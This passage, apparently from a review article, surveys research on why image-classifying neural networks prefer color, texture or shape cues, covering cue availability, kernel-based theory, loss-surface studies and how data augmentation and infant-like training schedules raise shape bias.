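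Part of this variation comes from how well each cue predicts the label. Ge and colleagues trained separate networks on the shape, the texture and the color of objects cut out of ImageNet photographs. On classes selected for distinctive shapes, the shape network reached 90% accuracy and the color network 71%. On classes selected for distinctive colors, the color network reached 82% and the shape network 70%. *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation* (2024) found shape and texture about equally useful for labeling every pixel in real-world pictures.

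## Why does one cue win over another that predicts equally well?

When two cues predict the label equally well, the labels cannot explain why a network uses one of them over the other. Most researchers try to explain it by availability, which means how easily a network can extract a cue from the picture. This explanation is circular if the only evidence that color is more available than shape is that networks use color. Availability therefore has to be measured independently of which cue the network ends up using, and the simplest candidate measure is how well a probe can decode each cue before training begins.

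### Decodability in untrained networks

An untrained network has random weights, but its activations still vary with the picture, so they contain some information about it. Hermann and Lampinen trained probes on the upper layers of an untrained AlexNet and an untrained ResNet-50, using Trifeature pictures with seven values of each cue. In both networks, the probes decoded all three cues better than chance, which was 14.3%. Color was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture. The probes decoded color perfectly from ResNet-50 and from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Training on redundant cues produced the same order.

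The match is encouraging, but it rests on few comparisons. Hermann and Lampinen linked only two pairs of cues, color with shape and shape with texture, so guessing would get both winners right a quarter of the time. The second architecture adds less evidence than it seems to, because both networks were given the same drawings. The researchers also kept the random starting weights fixed across experiments, so the results don't show how much the order varies with those weights. Even a perfect match wouldn't show that a cue wins because it is easy to decode. The color of an object that is red all over may be both easy to decode and quick to learn, without the first causing the second.

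The order also depends on the pictures. *Shape or Texture* (2021) tracked a ResNet-50 as it trained on ImageNet and estimated how many dimensions of its late-layer activations encoded shape and how many encoded texture. The activations were very sensitive to texture at the start, and shape became more prominent as training went on. An early advantage for texture in photographs would fit the texture preference that Geirhos and colleagues found in ImageNet networks. But counting dimensions is a different measurement from training a probe, so this result does not directly contradict the probe study.

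### A linear model with two perfect cues

A very small model shows how one of two perfect cues can win. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, and let each input consist of two numbers:

$$x = (ay,\; y)$$

Each number reveals the label perfectly, but the first is $a$ times as large. The model computes $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and answers with the sign of the result. Its weights start at zero. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that most quickly reduces the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. If the loss $\ell$ depends on $yf$, which is positive when the answer is correct, one step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by

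$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\ell'(yf)\,y\,x = -\eta\,\ell'(yf)\,(a,\; 1),$$

because $y$ times $y$ is always 1. Every step adds some multiple of $(a, 1)$, so the weights always have the form $c(a, 1)$. On a training input, the first cue then contributes $ca^2y$ to the output and the second contributes $cy$. The ratio is $a^2$ to 1.

With $a = 2$, the first cue contributes four times as much to the output as the second. If the model is trained to output the labels, training ends with weights of 0.4 and 0.2, which give contributions of 0.8 and 0.2. On the conflict input (2, −1), the output is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the model follows the first cue. Reversing the signs gives −0.6, so the stronger cue decides every conflict. Weights of 0 and 1 would also fit every training example and would make the model follow only the second cue, but gradient descent starting from zero never reaches them.

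A cue can also be large because it is spread over several inputs. If one cue appears in four inputs of size 1 and another appears in only one, each weight grows at the same rate, so the first cue again contributes four times as much. A cue that covers more pixels in a picture could gain an advantage this way.

Two cues can be equally decodable and still differ greatly in their influence on training. In this example, a probe could read either cue from the inputs with 100% accuracy, because its accuracy does not depend on one number being twice as large as the other.

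### Easy cues against better predictors

If availability matters, a sufficiently available cue should be able to beat a better predictor. Hermann and Lampinen tested this with strings of 32 binary digits instead of pictures. The first 16 digits contained an easy cue that a single linear layer could extract. The other 16 contained a hard cue based on XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two digits is 1. Neither digit alone predicts the answer, so a network needs at least one hidden layer to compute XOR.

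The researchers trained a small fully connected network on 256 examples. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy cue did. They measured the network's reliance on each cue by making the other one uninformative. When the easy cue matched the label 80% of the time, the network relied on it more than on the hard cue, although the hard cue was the better choice even for accuracy on the training task. The two cues erred independently, so only the hard cue was right in 18% of cases and only the easy cue in 8%. The hard cue was therefore right in 69% of the cases where they disagreed.

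In another condition, the easy cue matched the label only 65% of the time. Before training, probes could decode the easy cue with about 75% accuracy (chance was 50%) but could not decode the hard cue. The network learned the easy cue first, then relied on it less as it learned the hard one. A cue's early advantage therefore does not always last when the other cue predicts the label better.

This experiment tested only one pair of cues, in a small network with few training examples. In the theory of Marty and colleagues, larger training sets favor the better predictor, so more examples might have reversed the result at 80%.

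In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues varied availability and predictivity separately. Each example started as two random numbers, one for a "core" cue and one for a "shortcut" cue. The numbers tended to be positive in one class and negative in the other, and the strength of that tendency set each cue's predictivity. The core cue's sign indicated the class 90% of the time. They then multiplied each number by its own fixed list of 100 random values and added the two resulting lists to produce the input.

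They changed availability in two ways. Amplification multiplies a cue's list by a constant, like $a$ in the linear model. Nesting passes the list through one or more layers of a random network, so recovering the cue requires undoing more operations.

A good classifier should make some use of both cues, so using the shortcut is not in itself an error. The researchers therefore tested each network on a grid of 900 inputs covering all combinations of the two numbers and computed its reliance on the shortcut. If answers $\hat{y}$ are +1 or −1, and $s$ and $c$ are the signs of the shortcut and core numbers, the score amounts to

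$$\text{reliance} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i s_i\right| - \left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i c_i\right|\right).$$

A network's reliance is 1 if it always follows the shortcut, −1 if it always follows the core cue, and 0 if it relies on both equally. A network that follows the shortcut in three quarters of the cases where the two cues conflict would score 0.5. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that of the statistically optimal classifier.

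When both cues were 90% predictive, an eight-layer network relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, it preferred a shortcut that was less predictive than the core cue. Deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut in tests where it was 85% predictive and had 64 times the core cue's amplitude. Networks also preferred a cue nested under fewer layers when both cues had the same amplitude, so amplitude is not the only thing that makes a cue available.

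Nonlinear networks had a larger bias than linear ones. A single hidden layer was enough to produce the bias if it used ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, or a smooth S-shaped function. Linear models were relatively unbiased, which seems to contradict the derivation above. The difference is probably due to the data. In the derivation, the two cues always agree, so many combinations of weights fit equally well, and the one the model learns depends on the path of training. In the experiment by Hermann and colleagues, the cues sometimes disagree and sometimes predict the wrong label, so one combination is best. A linear model that trains for long enough should approach that combination regardless of how strong each cue is.

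### Size and noise in pictures

The same researchers also represented their two numbers in images, using the color of a circle for the shortcut value and the color of a square for the core value. They made the circle's area up to five times the square's. The larger the circle was relative to the square, the more a ResNet-18 relied on it. At four times the area, the network had a shortcut bias even when the circle predicted the class less well than the square. Textures and backgrounds often cover much of a photograph, which may be one reason networks use them.

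The researchers also tested the idea on photographs, using Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, a ResNet-18 made many more errors on birds with the wrong background, far more than the optimal classifier would. Accuracy on these birds improved when the researchers enlarged the birds, removed patches of the background or turned it gray. Such changes also affected how much a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet relied on the background when the researchers trained only its last layer on the bird pictures.

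Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, had already linked cue preference to pixel count. They drew three shapes, three textures and four colored circles, and made each of the 45 possible pairs of these items a class. They divided the classes into nine training sets of five, so that each item appeared in one class per set. After training a ResNet-18 on a set, they showed it pictures that combined items from different classes. For example, one class might pair a plus sign with a red circle, and another a blue circle with a square. The class the network chose for a picture of a plus sign and a blue circle would then show which of the two items mattered more.

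The ResNet-18 favored items that covered more pixels, whether they were shapes, textures or colors. When the researchers swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest items, the order of preference reversed. Items of similar size showed no consistent advantage for any type of cue. Wolff and Wolff call pixel count the signal and identify three kinds of noise that weaken a preference:

- Variation within a class, such as a blue that changes from picture to picture
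- Overlap between classes, such as a blue that is close to another class's green
- Absence from some of the class's training pictures

This supports the view that color has no inherent advantage. But pixel count cannot explain the Trifeature results, because each object's color, texture and shape covered the same pixels. Feinman and Lake's point that a single pixel can reveal color but not shape fits those results better. The noise terms in Wolff and Wolff's formula, signal minus noise, could account for some of the difference, since the tilt of shapes and textures varied in Trifeature. But variation in hue is hard to compare with variation in shape, and the formula provides no common unit for them.

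Their test also used separate objects, and the one representing color was always a circle. A blue circle differs from a square in shape as well as color, so a preference for either object is not purely a preference for the cue it was meant to represent.

### The neural tangent kernel

The most developed mathematical account uses the neural tangent kernel, which describes how training on one picture affects the output for another. For pictures $x$ and $x'$, it is the product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights:

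$$K(x, x') = \nabla_w f(x) \cdot \nabla_w f(x')$$

A large positive kernel value means that raising the output for $x'$ will also raise it for $x$. In the linear model, the gradient is the input, so the kernel is the dot product of the two inputs. The conflict input (2, −1) has a kernel value of 3 with the training input (2, 1) and −3 with (−2, −1). Training therefore moves the conflict input's output toward the label of (2, 1), which has the same value for the stronger cue.

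In an extremely wide network, the kernel hardly changes during training, so the course of training is predictable. Each eigenfunction of the kernel is a pattern of outputs across all the pictures. Applying the kernel to this pattern only multiplies it by a constant, the eigenvalue $\lambda$. With squared error as the loss and a learning rate of $\eta$, the error along this pattern shrinks with time $t$ as $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$. The network therefore learns patterns with large eigenvalues first, a tendency known as spectral bias.

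For the four inputs (±2, ±1), the pattern that follows the first cue has an eigenvalue of 16, and the one that follows the second has an eigenvalue of 4. If one label followed the first cue and another followed the second, the error on the second label would still be about 32% when the error on the first had fallen to 1%.

Hermann and colleagues used this framework to study a network with one very wide ReLU layer. They proved, under several approximations, that it favors the more available of two equally predictive cues, while a linear network does not. The ReLU network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the cue's amplification and $\mu$ is the distance of its class averages from zero. Since $\mu$ rises with predictivity, a less predictive cue can make up the difference with greater amplification. For example, $\mu$ is about 1.04 for a cue that is 85%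 predictive and 1.28 for one that is 90% predictive, so the first cue would need about 24% more amplification to match the second.

The theorem is more informative about the direction of the effect than about its size. The researchers measure sensitivity by how the network's function changes when they rescale one cue, and the difference between the cues first appears in the ninth derivative of that measure. The claim that linear networks have no bias also depends on this choice of measure. In the researchers' formula for the linear kernel, the learned function weights each cue's original value by $a^2\mu$, as in the small model above.

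Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, apply the kernel to cases where a shortcut matches the label in most training pictures but not all. They treat the data as clusters. For example, most waterbird pictures belong to a large cluster with water backgrounds, and a few belong to a small cluster with land backgrounds. In a linear network, eigenfunctions that point toward large clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster.

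Their second result concerns what remains after training. If the cluster centers are perpendicular to one another and lie at distance 1 from zero, the fully trained linear model gives the direction of a cluster a weight of size

$$|w| = \frac{\pi}{\sigma^2 + \pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the cluster's share of the data and $\sigma^2$ is the average variance within clusters. With a variance of 0.1, a cluster with 45% of the pictures gets a weight of 0.82 and one with 5% gets 0.33. With a variance of 0.001, both weights are close to 1. The shortcut thus keeps an advantage after training only because pictures within a cluster differ from one another.

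Lim and colleagues looked for the same pattern in small ReLU networks with two convolutional layers. In Waterbirds, the eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues depended mostly on the background. In images of handwritten digits with a small corner patch that usually indicated the class, they depended on the patch. These results agree with the theory, although it covers only linear networks and idealized clusters. The theory explains how a majority of examples strengthens a cue, but it doesn't address why one of two perfectly redundant cues wins, because redundant cues have no minority cluster in which they disagree.

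The training method may matter as well as the cue. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, also find that networks first learn the cues that account for the most variation in the data. On colored digits, their network learned color quickly and shape only later. Their theory implies that computing each step from the whole training set favors the shortcut, while using small random batches favors the more reliable cue. In their experiments, smaller batches did reduce the shortcut bias. Hermann and Lampinen used the whole training set at each step in their XOR experiment, which could have helped the easy cue. However, the theory assumes that separate parts of the network already specialize in the two cues, and it concerns shortcuts that sometimes fail.

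### The loss surface

Scimeca and colleagues looked for an explanation in the loss surface, which is the loss as a function of all the network's weights. A solution is a combination of weights with almost no loss on the training pictures. When any one cue is enough to predict the label, some solutions follow color, others follow shape, and so on. If color solutions occupy much more of the weight space, training should be more likely to end at one of them.

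Networks trained on redundant cues rarely learn to follow an unpopular cue such as orientation. To get a network that does, the researchers trained a ResNet-20 on the full grid of cue combinations, with every picture labeled by orientation. They then made three comparisons on the training pictures with redundant cues.

When the weights were moved in random directions, the loss rose more slowly around color solutions than around orientation solutions, so the loss surface was flatter around color. A second experiment estimated each cue's basin of attraction, the region of starting weights from which training leads to that cue, by disturbing a solution's weights by larger and larger amounts and training again. Networks that started from a disturbed color solution went back to following color, even after a large disturbance. Those that started near shape, size or orientation solutions switched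 to color more often as the disturbance grew.

Finally, they found a path of almost zero loss from a color solution to an orientation solution and tested the networks along it. The networks followed color along most of the path and switched to orientation only near the orientation end.

The researchers trace these differences to complexity. Earlier theoretical work suggests that if one picks a network's weights at random, the probability of getting a particular function $f$ falls exponentially with its complexity $C(f)$:

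$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-\alpha C(f) + \beta}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants, and complexity means the length of the shortest program that computes the function. Nobody can calculate that length in general, so Scimeca and colleagues estimated it by the number of weights in the smallest ResNet-20 that could learn a cue's labels with under 1% training error. The table compares this estimate with the order in which a standard ResNet-20 preferred the cues in dSprites, and with the order of their basin sizes.

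| Cue | Weights needed | Preference | Basin size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 1,200 | 1st | 1st |
| Size | 4,600 | 2nd | 3rd |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3rd | 2nd |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 | 4th | 4th |

On dSprites, complexity matches the order of preference exactly, but basin size does not, since shape has a larger basin than the size cue and networks still prefer size. On face photographs, basin size follows the order of preference, but the researchers did not estimate complexity there. Gradient descent also does not pick weights at random, so the number of solutions of each kind need not determine where training ends. The measurements show that color solutions are common and easy to reach in this network, which is roughly what one would expect given that training usually finds them.

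### Measuring availability in advance

The complexity estimate avoids the circular argument in one respect, because the researchers trained separate networks on each cue and never looked at which cue won. Marty and colleagues used the same strategy with a different measure. They trained networks on data in which only one cue was informative and added up the excess loss on new examples until the network had learned the cue. This total is high for a cue that takes many examples to learn.

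From these costs and from how well each cue predicted the label, they calculated the training set size at which a network should switch from one cue to another. They then trained networks with both cues present and recorded when they switched. Across their variants of the colored-digit task, the predicted and observed sizes correlated at 0.976. This is probably the best evidence that availability can predict which cue a network learns, not just describe it afterward, though all the pictures were small digits with added colors and patterns. The method measures availability before the cues compete, but it still requires training.

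Other methods use only the untrained network. In *Neural Anisotropy Directions* (2020), Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained CNNs to separate two classes that differed only by a faint striped pattern hidden in noise. A linear classifier can do this for any such pattern. Most of the CNNs fitted the training examples almost perfectly, but their accuracy on new examples depended heavily on the width and angle of the stripes. Removing the pooling layers made these differences in accuracy much smaller.

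The researchers found a way to rank such patterns from the gradients of randomly initialized networks, without any training data. They report that the ranking also helps determine which features CNNs use on CIFAR-10. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) describes a later hypothesis that these preferences persist through training. But each pattern is a fixed arrangement of light and dark pixels, and a triangle that can appear anywhere and at any angle does not correspond to a single pattern. The ranking therefore does not directly predict whether a network will favor shape, texture or color.

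The neural tangent kernel offers a more flexible measure. Lim and colleagues define a cue's availability as

$$A = \frac{g^\top K g}{\lVert g \rVert^2\,\lVert K \rVert_F},$$

where $K$ is the table of kernel values for a sample of pictures, $\lVert K \rVert_F$ is its overall size, and $g$ lists the label, +1 or −1, that the cue would give each picture. For the four inputs (±2, ±1), availability is 0.97 for the first cue and 0.24 for the second. Researchers can compute this before training, but they have to choose the pictures carefully. If two cues are redundant in the sample, they give every picture the same label, so $g$ is identical for both and so is their availability. The measure can separate redundant cues only on pictures where they disagree.

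In digit pictures with a patch in the corner, larger patches had higher availability, as expected. On Waterbirds and celebrity faces, shortcut labels had higher availability than the true labels. But Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut labels for these photographs by inspecting the trained network's answers, so this comparison partly depends on the outcome it is supposed to explain.

The measure also failed in one of the tests. With smaller birds and a ResNet-18 that started from random weights, the background had lower availability than the true label, yet the network's final predictions agreed more with the background. The network had at first classified almost every image as a landbird because landbirds were the majority, and these early predictions distorted the comparison.

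Earlier training can also change how available a cue is. Lim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs where most cats were dark and most dogs were light. When the network started from random weights, the color-based label was more available and the network depended on it. When it started from weights trained on ImageNet, which includes many cats and dogs, the true label was more available and the network depended mostly on that. The availability of a cue can therefore differ between networks with the same architecture.

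With photographs, researchers have mostly inferred a cue's availability from how networks behave. Hermann and colleagues concluded that the background in Waterbirds was more available than the bird because networks relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. This interpretation is more convincing because reliance fell when the researchers made the background smaller or less colorful. But none of these studies ranked the availability of shape, texture and color in ordinary photographs before training and then checked whether a network relied most on the top-ranked cue.

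## How much do training images and data augmentation set the preference?

CNNs can learn to classify pictures by shape at least as easily as by texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found this by training AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures whose shape and texture varied independently, with labels that depended on only one of them. Because the architectures could learn shape easily, the researchers looked for the source of the texture preference in ImageNet and in how engineers prepare its photographs for training. In a later experiment, changing the training pictures alone raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 from 34% to 90%.

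### Learning one cue at a time

Hermann and colleagues used three sets of images, each with a different kind of texture. The first was the 1,200 cue-conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues. The second came from ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs corrupted with noise, fog, motion blur and similar effects. Here the type of corruption counted as the texture and the object as the shape. The third contained Navon figures, the large letters made of small letters mentioned earlier, named after the psychologist David Navon, who found that people process the large letter faster than the small ones. The researchers drew every pairing of two different letters in five positions, which gave 3,250 figures, and tilted each by up to 45 degrees.

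Only the Navon figures allow a fair comparison between shape and texture. With the other two sets, nobody knows how well even a perfect classifier could recover either one. People whom Geirhos and colleagues told to go by texture named it correctly for only 14.2% of the cue-conflict images, against a chance level of 6.25%. In the Navon figures, naming the shape and naming the texture use the same 26 letters at different sizes, and the lowest possible error rate is the same for both tasks.

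On these figures, both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. AlexNet also needed fewer pictures and less training to learn the large letter. In the same test, a BagNet, the type of CNN that cannot relate distant parts of a picture, learned the small letters better. Naming the large letter therefore seems to require global shape, so the ordinary CNNs must have learned to use it.

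The experiment shows that a CNN can learn the large letters when the small ones carry no information about the label, but not which it would use if both predicted the label. It also compares large shapes with small ones, so the result may not hold for textures such as fur or brickwork. Still, it does rule out the simplest explanation of the texture preference, that CNNs are bad at learning global shape.

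### Stylized-ImageNet

Training on Stylized-ImageNet, the set of repainted photographs, raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. Geirhos and colleagues repainted each photograph in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434, and kept the original label. One lemur might get the brushstrokes of a watercolor and another those of an oil painting, but the animal's outline mostly survives. In many categories, the retrained network preferred shape almost as strongly as people do.

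The style transfer method described earlier adjusts each picture many times, which would have taken far too long for more than a million photographs, so the researchers used a faster method called AdaIN. It rescales the activations of each filter so that their average and spread match those of the painting, and a second network turns the result back into a picture. Because the test images were made with the earlier method, the network also could not score well on the test just by learning the quirks of the algorithm that made its training images.

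Geirhos and colleagues trained BagNets on both datasets to check that local textures were no longer enough. The table gives the percentage of pictures for which the correct label was among a network's top five predictions. The number after each BagNet is the width in pixels of the largest patch it can use.

| | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet, tested on Stylized-ImageNet | Trained on Stylized-ImageNet, tested on ImageNet |
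|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 79.0 | 16.4 | 82.6 |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4 | 48.9 | 4.2 | 53.0 |
| BagNet-17 | 80.3 | 29.3 | 2.5 | 32.6 |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0 | 10.0 | 1.4 | 10.9 |

A network that sees only patches of 9 by 9 pixels scored 70.0% on ordinary photographs but only 10.0% on stylized ones. Stylized images are harder for every network, but ResNet-50, which can combine information from the whole image, lost only 14 points. BagNet-33 still reached 48.9% on them, so a fair amount of local information remains after stylization, probably including local shapes such as eyes and beaks. A network could raise its shape bias by relying on these local shapes.

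In the last two columns, ResNet-50 did badly on stylized pictures after training on photographs, but it scored 82.6% on photographs after training only on stylized pictures. It could still use what it had learned from outlines and parts when the pictures had their original textures.

The preference for shape does not last if training continues on ordinary photographs. Kim and colleagues measured a shape bias of 36.6% in a ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues had trained on a mixture of stylized and ordinary pictures, compared with 22.2% in a standard ResNet-50. After further training on ordinary ImageNet, where texture predicts the label, the network went back to using texture and its shape bias fell to 22.9%.

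Training pictures can also push a network toward texture. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (2025) describes networks trained on photographs that were cut into 28-by-28-pixel squares and shuffled, which destroys the global shape but leaves most of the texture intact. These networks had an extreme texture bias, while networks trained on stylized pictures had an extreme shape bias.

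### Random crops

Default training doesn't include stylized images, so they can't explain the usual texture preference. Random crops are a better candidate because most ImageNet training uses them. If crop areas are uniformly distributed between the usual limits of 8% and 100% of the photograph, about 46% of crops contain less than half of it. Such crops often cut off part of a large object's outline, which makes shape a less reliable cue than in the original photographs.

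Hermann and colleagues tested the effect of random cropping by training each of four architectures on ImageNet twice, once with random crops and once with a fixed center crop. The figures are percentages.

| | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, center crops | ImageNet accuracy, random crops | ImageNet accuracy, center crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2 | 37.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| VGG-16 | 11.2 | 15.8 | 71.8 | 62.5 |
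| ResNet-50 | 19.5 | 28.4 | 76.6 | 70.7 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1 | 27.9 | 80.3 | 77.3 |

Center crops raised the shape bias of all four networks, but they all still preferred texture. Random cropping therefore explains only part of the preference.

Center crops also give a network less variety, because it always sees the same part of each photograph. That is probably why accuracy fell, and it might have affected the shape bias too. A follow-up experiment kept the crops random but raised the minimum crop area in steps from 8% to 64% of the image. As the crops got larger, ResNet-50's shape bias rose and its accuracy fell. This supports the explanation that small crops cut off objects' outlines, although larger crops also overlap more, giving less variety.

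AlexNet's 28.2% is well below the 42.9% that Geirhos and colleagues originally measured using a version written in different software. They later measured 25.3% for a version trained with standard random crops. So two versions of the same architecture can differ by almost 18 points, more than any of the differences between crops in the table.

### Color distortion, blur and noise

Most ImageNet photographs were taken in good light, whereas people see objects in many conditions. Hermann and colleagues suspected that more varied images would make a network more likely to use shape. They trained ResNet-50 with several kinds of augmentation, each applied to a random half of the images.

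Among single augmentations, random noise raised the shape bias most, from 19.5% to 30.7%. Color distortion raised it to 25.8%, blur to 25.2%, and a filter that keeps mainly edges to 24.8%. Rotating the pictures by quarter turns or blanking out a square made little difference. This pattern makes sense if augmentations raise the shape bias by making texture less reliable. Noise and blur damage fine surface detail more than large outlines, while rotating a picture of a cat leaves its fur intact.

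The researchers then combined the augmentations. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it. Shape match and texture match are shares of all the conflict images, and every figure is a percentage.

| | Shape bias | Shape match | Texture match | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 76.6 |
| Color distortion added | 25.8 | 15.3 | 44.2 | 76.9 |
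| Blur added | 30.7 | 17.2 | 38.8 | 76.8 |
| Noise added | 36.1 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 75.9 |
| Crops of at least 64% of the area | 48.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 73.5 |
| Augmentation of 75% of pictures | 55.2 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 72.0 |
| Training three times as long | 62.2 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 71.1 |

The final network chose shape over texture 62.2% of the time, although it had trained on the same photographs and 1,000 labels as the first. Stylized images were therefore not necessary for a network to prefer shape. The 62.2% is still far below the 95.9% that Geirhos and colleagues measured in people.

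Shape match more than tripled, while the share of answers that matched neither cue hardly changed, at 39.9% for the first network and 38.4% for the last. Many answers that would have matched texture matched shape instead. The shape bias therefore didn't rise simply because the networks got worse at recognizing texture, which can raise it on its own.

The first three additions (color distortion, blur and noise) together raised the shape bias by 16.6 points and lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 0.7 points. The larger crops, stronger augmentation and longer training raised the shape bias by another 26.1 points and lowered accuracy by 4.8 points.

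The gain from each augmentation depends on the order of the rows. Noise added 11.2 points on its own but only 5.4 after color distortion and blur. The separate gains from these three augmentations add up to 23.2 points, more than the 16.6 they achieved together, although Hermann and colleagues call the effects additive. The augmentations probably overlap because each makes some of the same surface detail unreliable.

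Higher learning rates also strengthened the shape bias when the researchers trained ResNet-50 on 16 broad ImageNet categories. They suggest that the larger steps make training more random, which may work a little like adding noise to the images.

### When the competing cue is color

Whether an augmentation favors shape depends on which cue shape competes with. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) trained vision transformers on video from cameras worn on people's heads. The training used no labels and rewarded the networks for giving similar activations to frames less than about a third of a second apart. They then compared the networks' activations for 16 objects that combined four shapes with four colors.

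Untrained networks grouped the objects by color, and so did networks trained without augmentation. Adding blur, random crops and mirror images didn't change this. But when the researchers turned some frames gray or randomly shifted their colors, the networks learned to group the objects by shape. In the ImageNet experiments, blur had made networks rely more on shape and less on texture, but blurring an object doesn't remove its color.

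A simple artificial retina also led networks to group objects by shape. Color-sensitive cells in the human eye are most densely packed at the center of vision, so the researchers left color in a small central region of each frame and made the rest gray. All but the smallest of four networks then grouped by shape, but they grouped by color when the color region was larger.

The variety of views mattered too. The same researchers simulated what a newly hatched chick would see if it grew up with a single rotating object. They used augmentations, including grayscale and color shifts, throughout. When the simulated chick moved around freely and turned its head, nine of ten transformers of one size learned to group new objects by shape. Only four of ten did when the chick never moved closer to the object or farther away. CNNs with the same training objective needed less variety, learning shape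 under nearly all conditions. Neither architecture learned shape when the frames were shuffled.

### Training that imitates infant vision

Newborns' vision is blurry, pale and low in contrast, and it takes years to mature. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) based a training schedule on this development. They collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and used them to degrade the training images, starting with what a newborn might see.

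Each picture goes through three changes, which depend on the simulated age $t$ in months. Blur imitates limited sharpness of vision. A mixture of the color picture and its gray version imitates limited color vision:

$$I_t = (1 - S_t)\,I_{\text{gray}} + S_t\,I_{\text{color}}$$

Here $S_t$ rises from 0 at birth to 1 in adulthood. To imitate limited contrast sensitivity, the program breaks the picture down into waves of different widths and directions, using a Fourier transform, and deletes every wave weaker than a threshold:

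$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1 - C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\; 1)}$$

$P_{\max}$ is the strength of the strongest wave in the picture, and $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers choose $\beta$, which sets the threshold at birth, and $\lambda$, which affects how quickly the threshold falls. If $C_t$ is close to 0 at birth and $\beta$ is 0.0001, the program deletes every wave weaker than a ten-thousandth of the strongest. The remaining waves mostly carry the overall structure of objects, while many of the deleted ones carry texture.

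A ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories, had a shape bias of 34%. One version of a developmental schedule, which simulates development by training on degraded pictures, raised the shape bias to 70% and accuracy from 63.0% to 65.0%. A second version reached a shape bias of 83% but lost 4.3 points of accuracy, and a third reached 90%. The versions with a higher shape bias simulated slower development, so the network spent more of its training on degraded pictures. The schedule also increased the shape bias of eight other architectures, including vision transformers.

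The contrast changes had the largest effect on shape bias. A network trained with only these changes had a shape bias of 73%, compared with 85% for one trained with all three changes. Blur alone gave 41%, and blur with reduced color gave 44%. Earlier work on infant-like training concentrated on blur, which may explain its smaller effects. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the gap between contrast alone (73%) and blur alone (41%) is large.

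When Lu and colleagues shuffled the order of the simulated ages, the network gave fewer shape answers than with the natural order, particularly in the middle and later parts of training. With the natural order, a strong shape bias appeared at a simulated age of about 20 months and stayed fairly stable as the pictures became clearer. In contrast, the network that was trained on stylized pictures and then on ordinary ones lost its shape bias. The bias may last longer when texture returns gradually, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to tell.

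The very high scores partly reflect how the researchers chose their settings. They tried a range of values for the speed of development, $\beta$ and $\lambda$ on a smaller dataset, and picked the three versions based on their shape bias and accuracy. The same settings also raised shape bias on ecoset and ImageNet. This is good evidence that the method works with different training photographs, but not that it would do equally well on a different test of shape.

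A related method had much weaker effects. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained networks without labels on video from a camera worn by a young child. Over the first 30% of training, the frames went from nearly gray to full color and from blurry to sharp. Throughout training, the method also encouraged similar activations for neighboring frames. The table compares the resulting shape bias, in percent, with that of standard training. SimCLR and DINO are methods of training without labels.

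| | Infant-like training | Standard training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet with SimCLR | 45.1 | 41.1 |
| ViT with SimCLR | 29.1 | 19.8 |
| ResNet with DINO | 24.0 | 19.3 |
| ViT with DINO | 19.2 | 19.1 |

Only the ViT with SimCLR improved by more than five points, and the ViT with DINO hardly changed. The test covered just three object classes. Cai and colleagues also calculated shape bias differently, dividing a network's shape answers by the number of images to which any of three compared networks gave a shape or texture answer. A score below 50% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a network preferred texture. Cai and colleagues call the result a human-like shape bias, which seems too strong for such small gains. Their schedule did not include changes in contrast, which had by far the largest effect in Lu and colleagues' experiments.

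### Why texture wins on ImageNet but not in Trifeature

Networks learned shape better than texture on the Trifeature drawings, which have redundant cues. After training on ImageNet, the same architectures usually classify images by texture. The two results come from different measurements and very different pictures, so they need not contradict each other.

Hermann and Lampinen probed the networks they trained on Trifeature, whereas the ImageNet result is based on the networks' answers. When Hermann, Chen and Kornblith probed an ImageNet-trained AlexNet, they could decode the shape of cue-conflict images with 77.9% accuracy and the texture with 65.6%. Shape was easier to decode than texture, as it was on Trifeature, even though AlexNet more often answered with the texture. In ResNet-50, texture was easier to decode, at 80.9% against 66.2% for shape.

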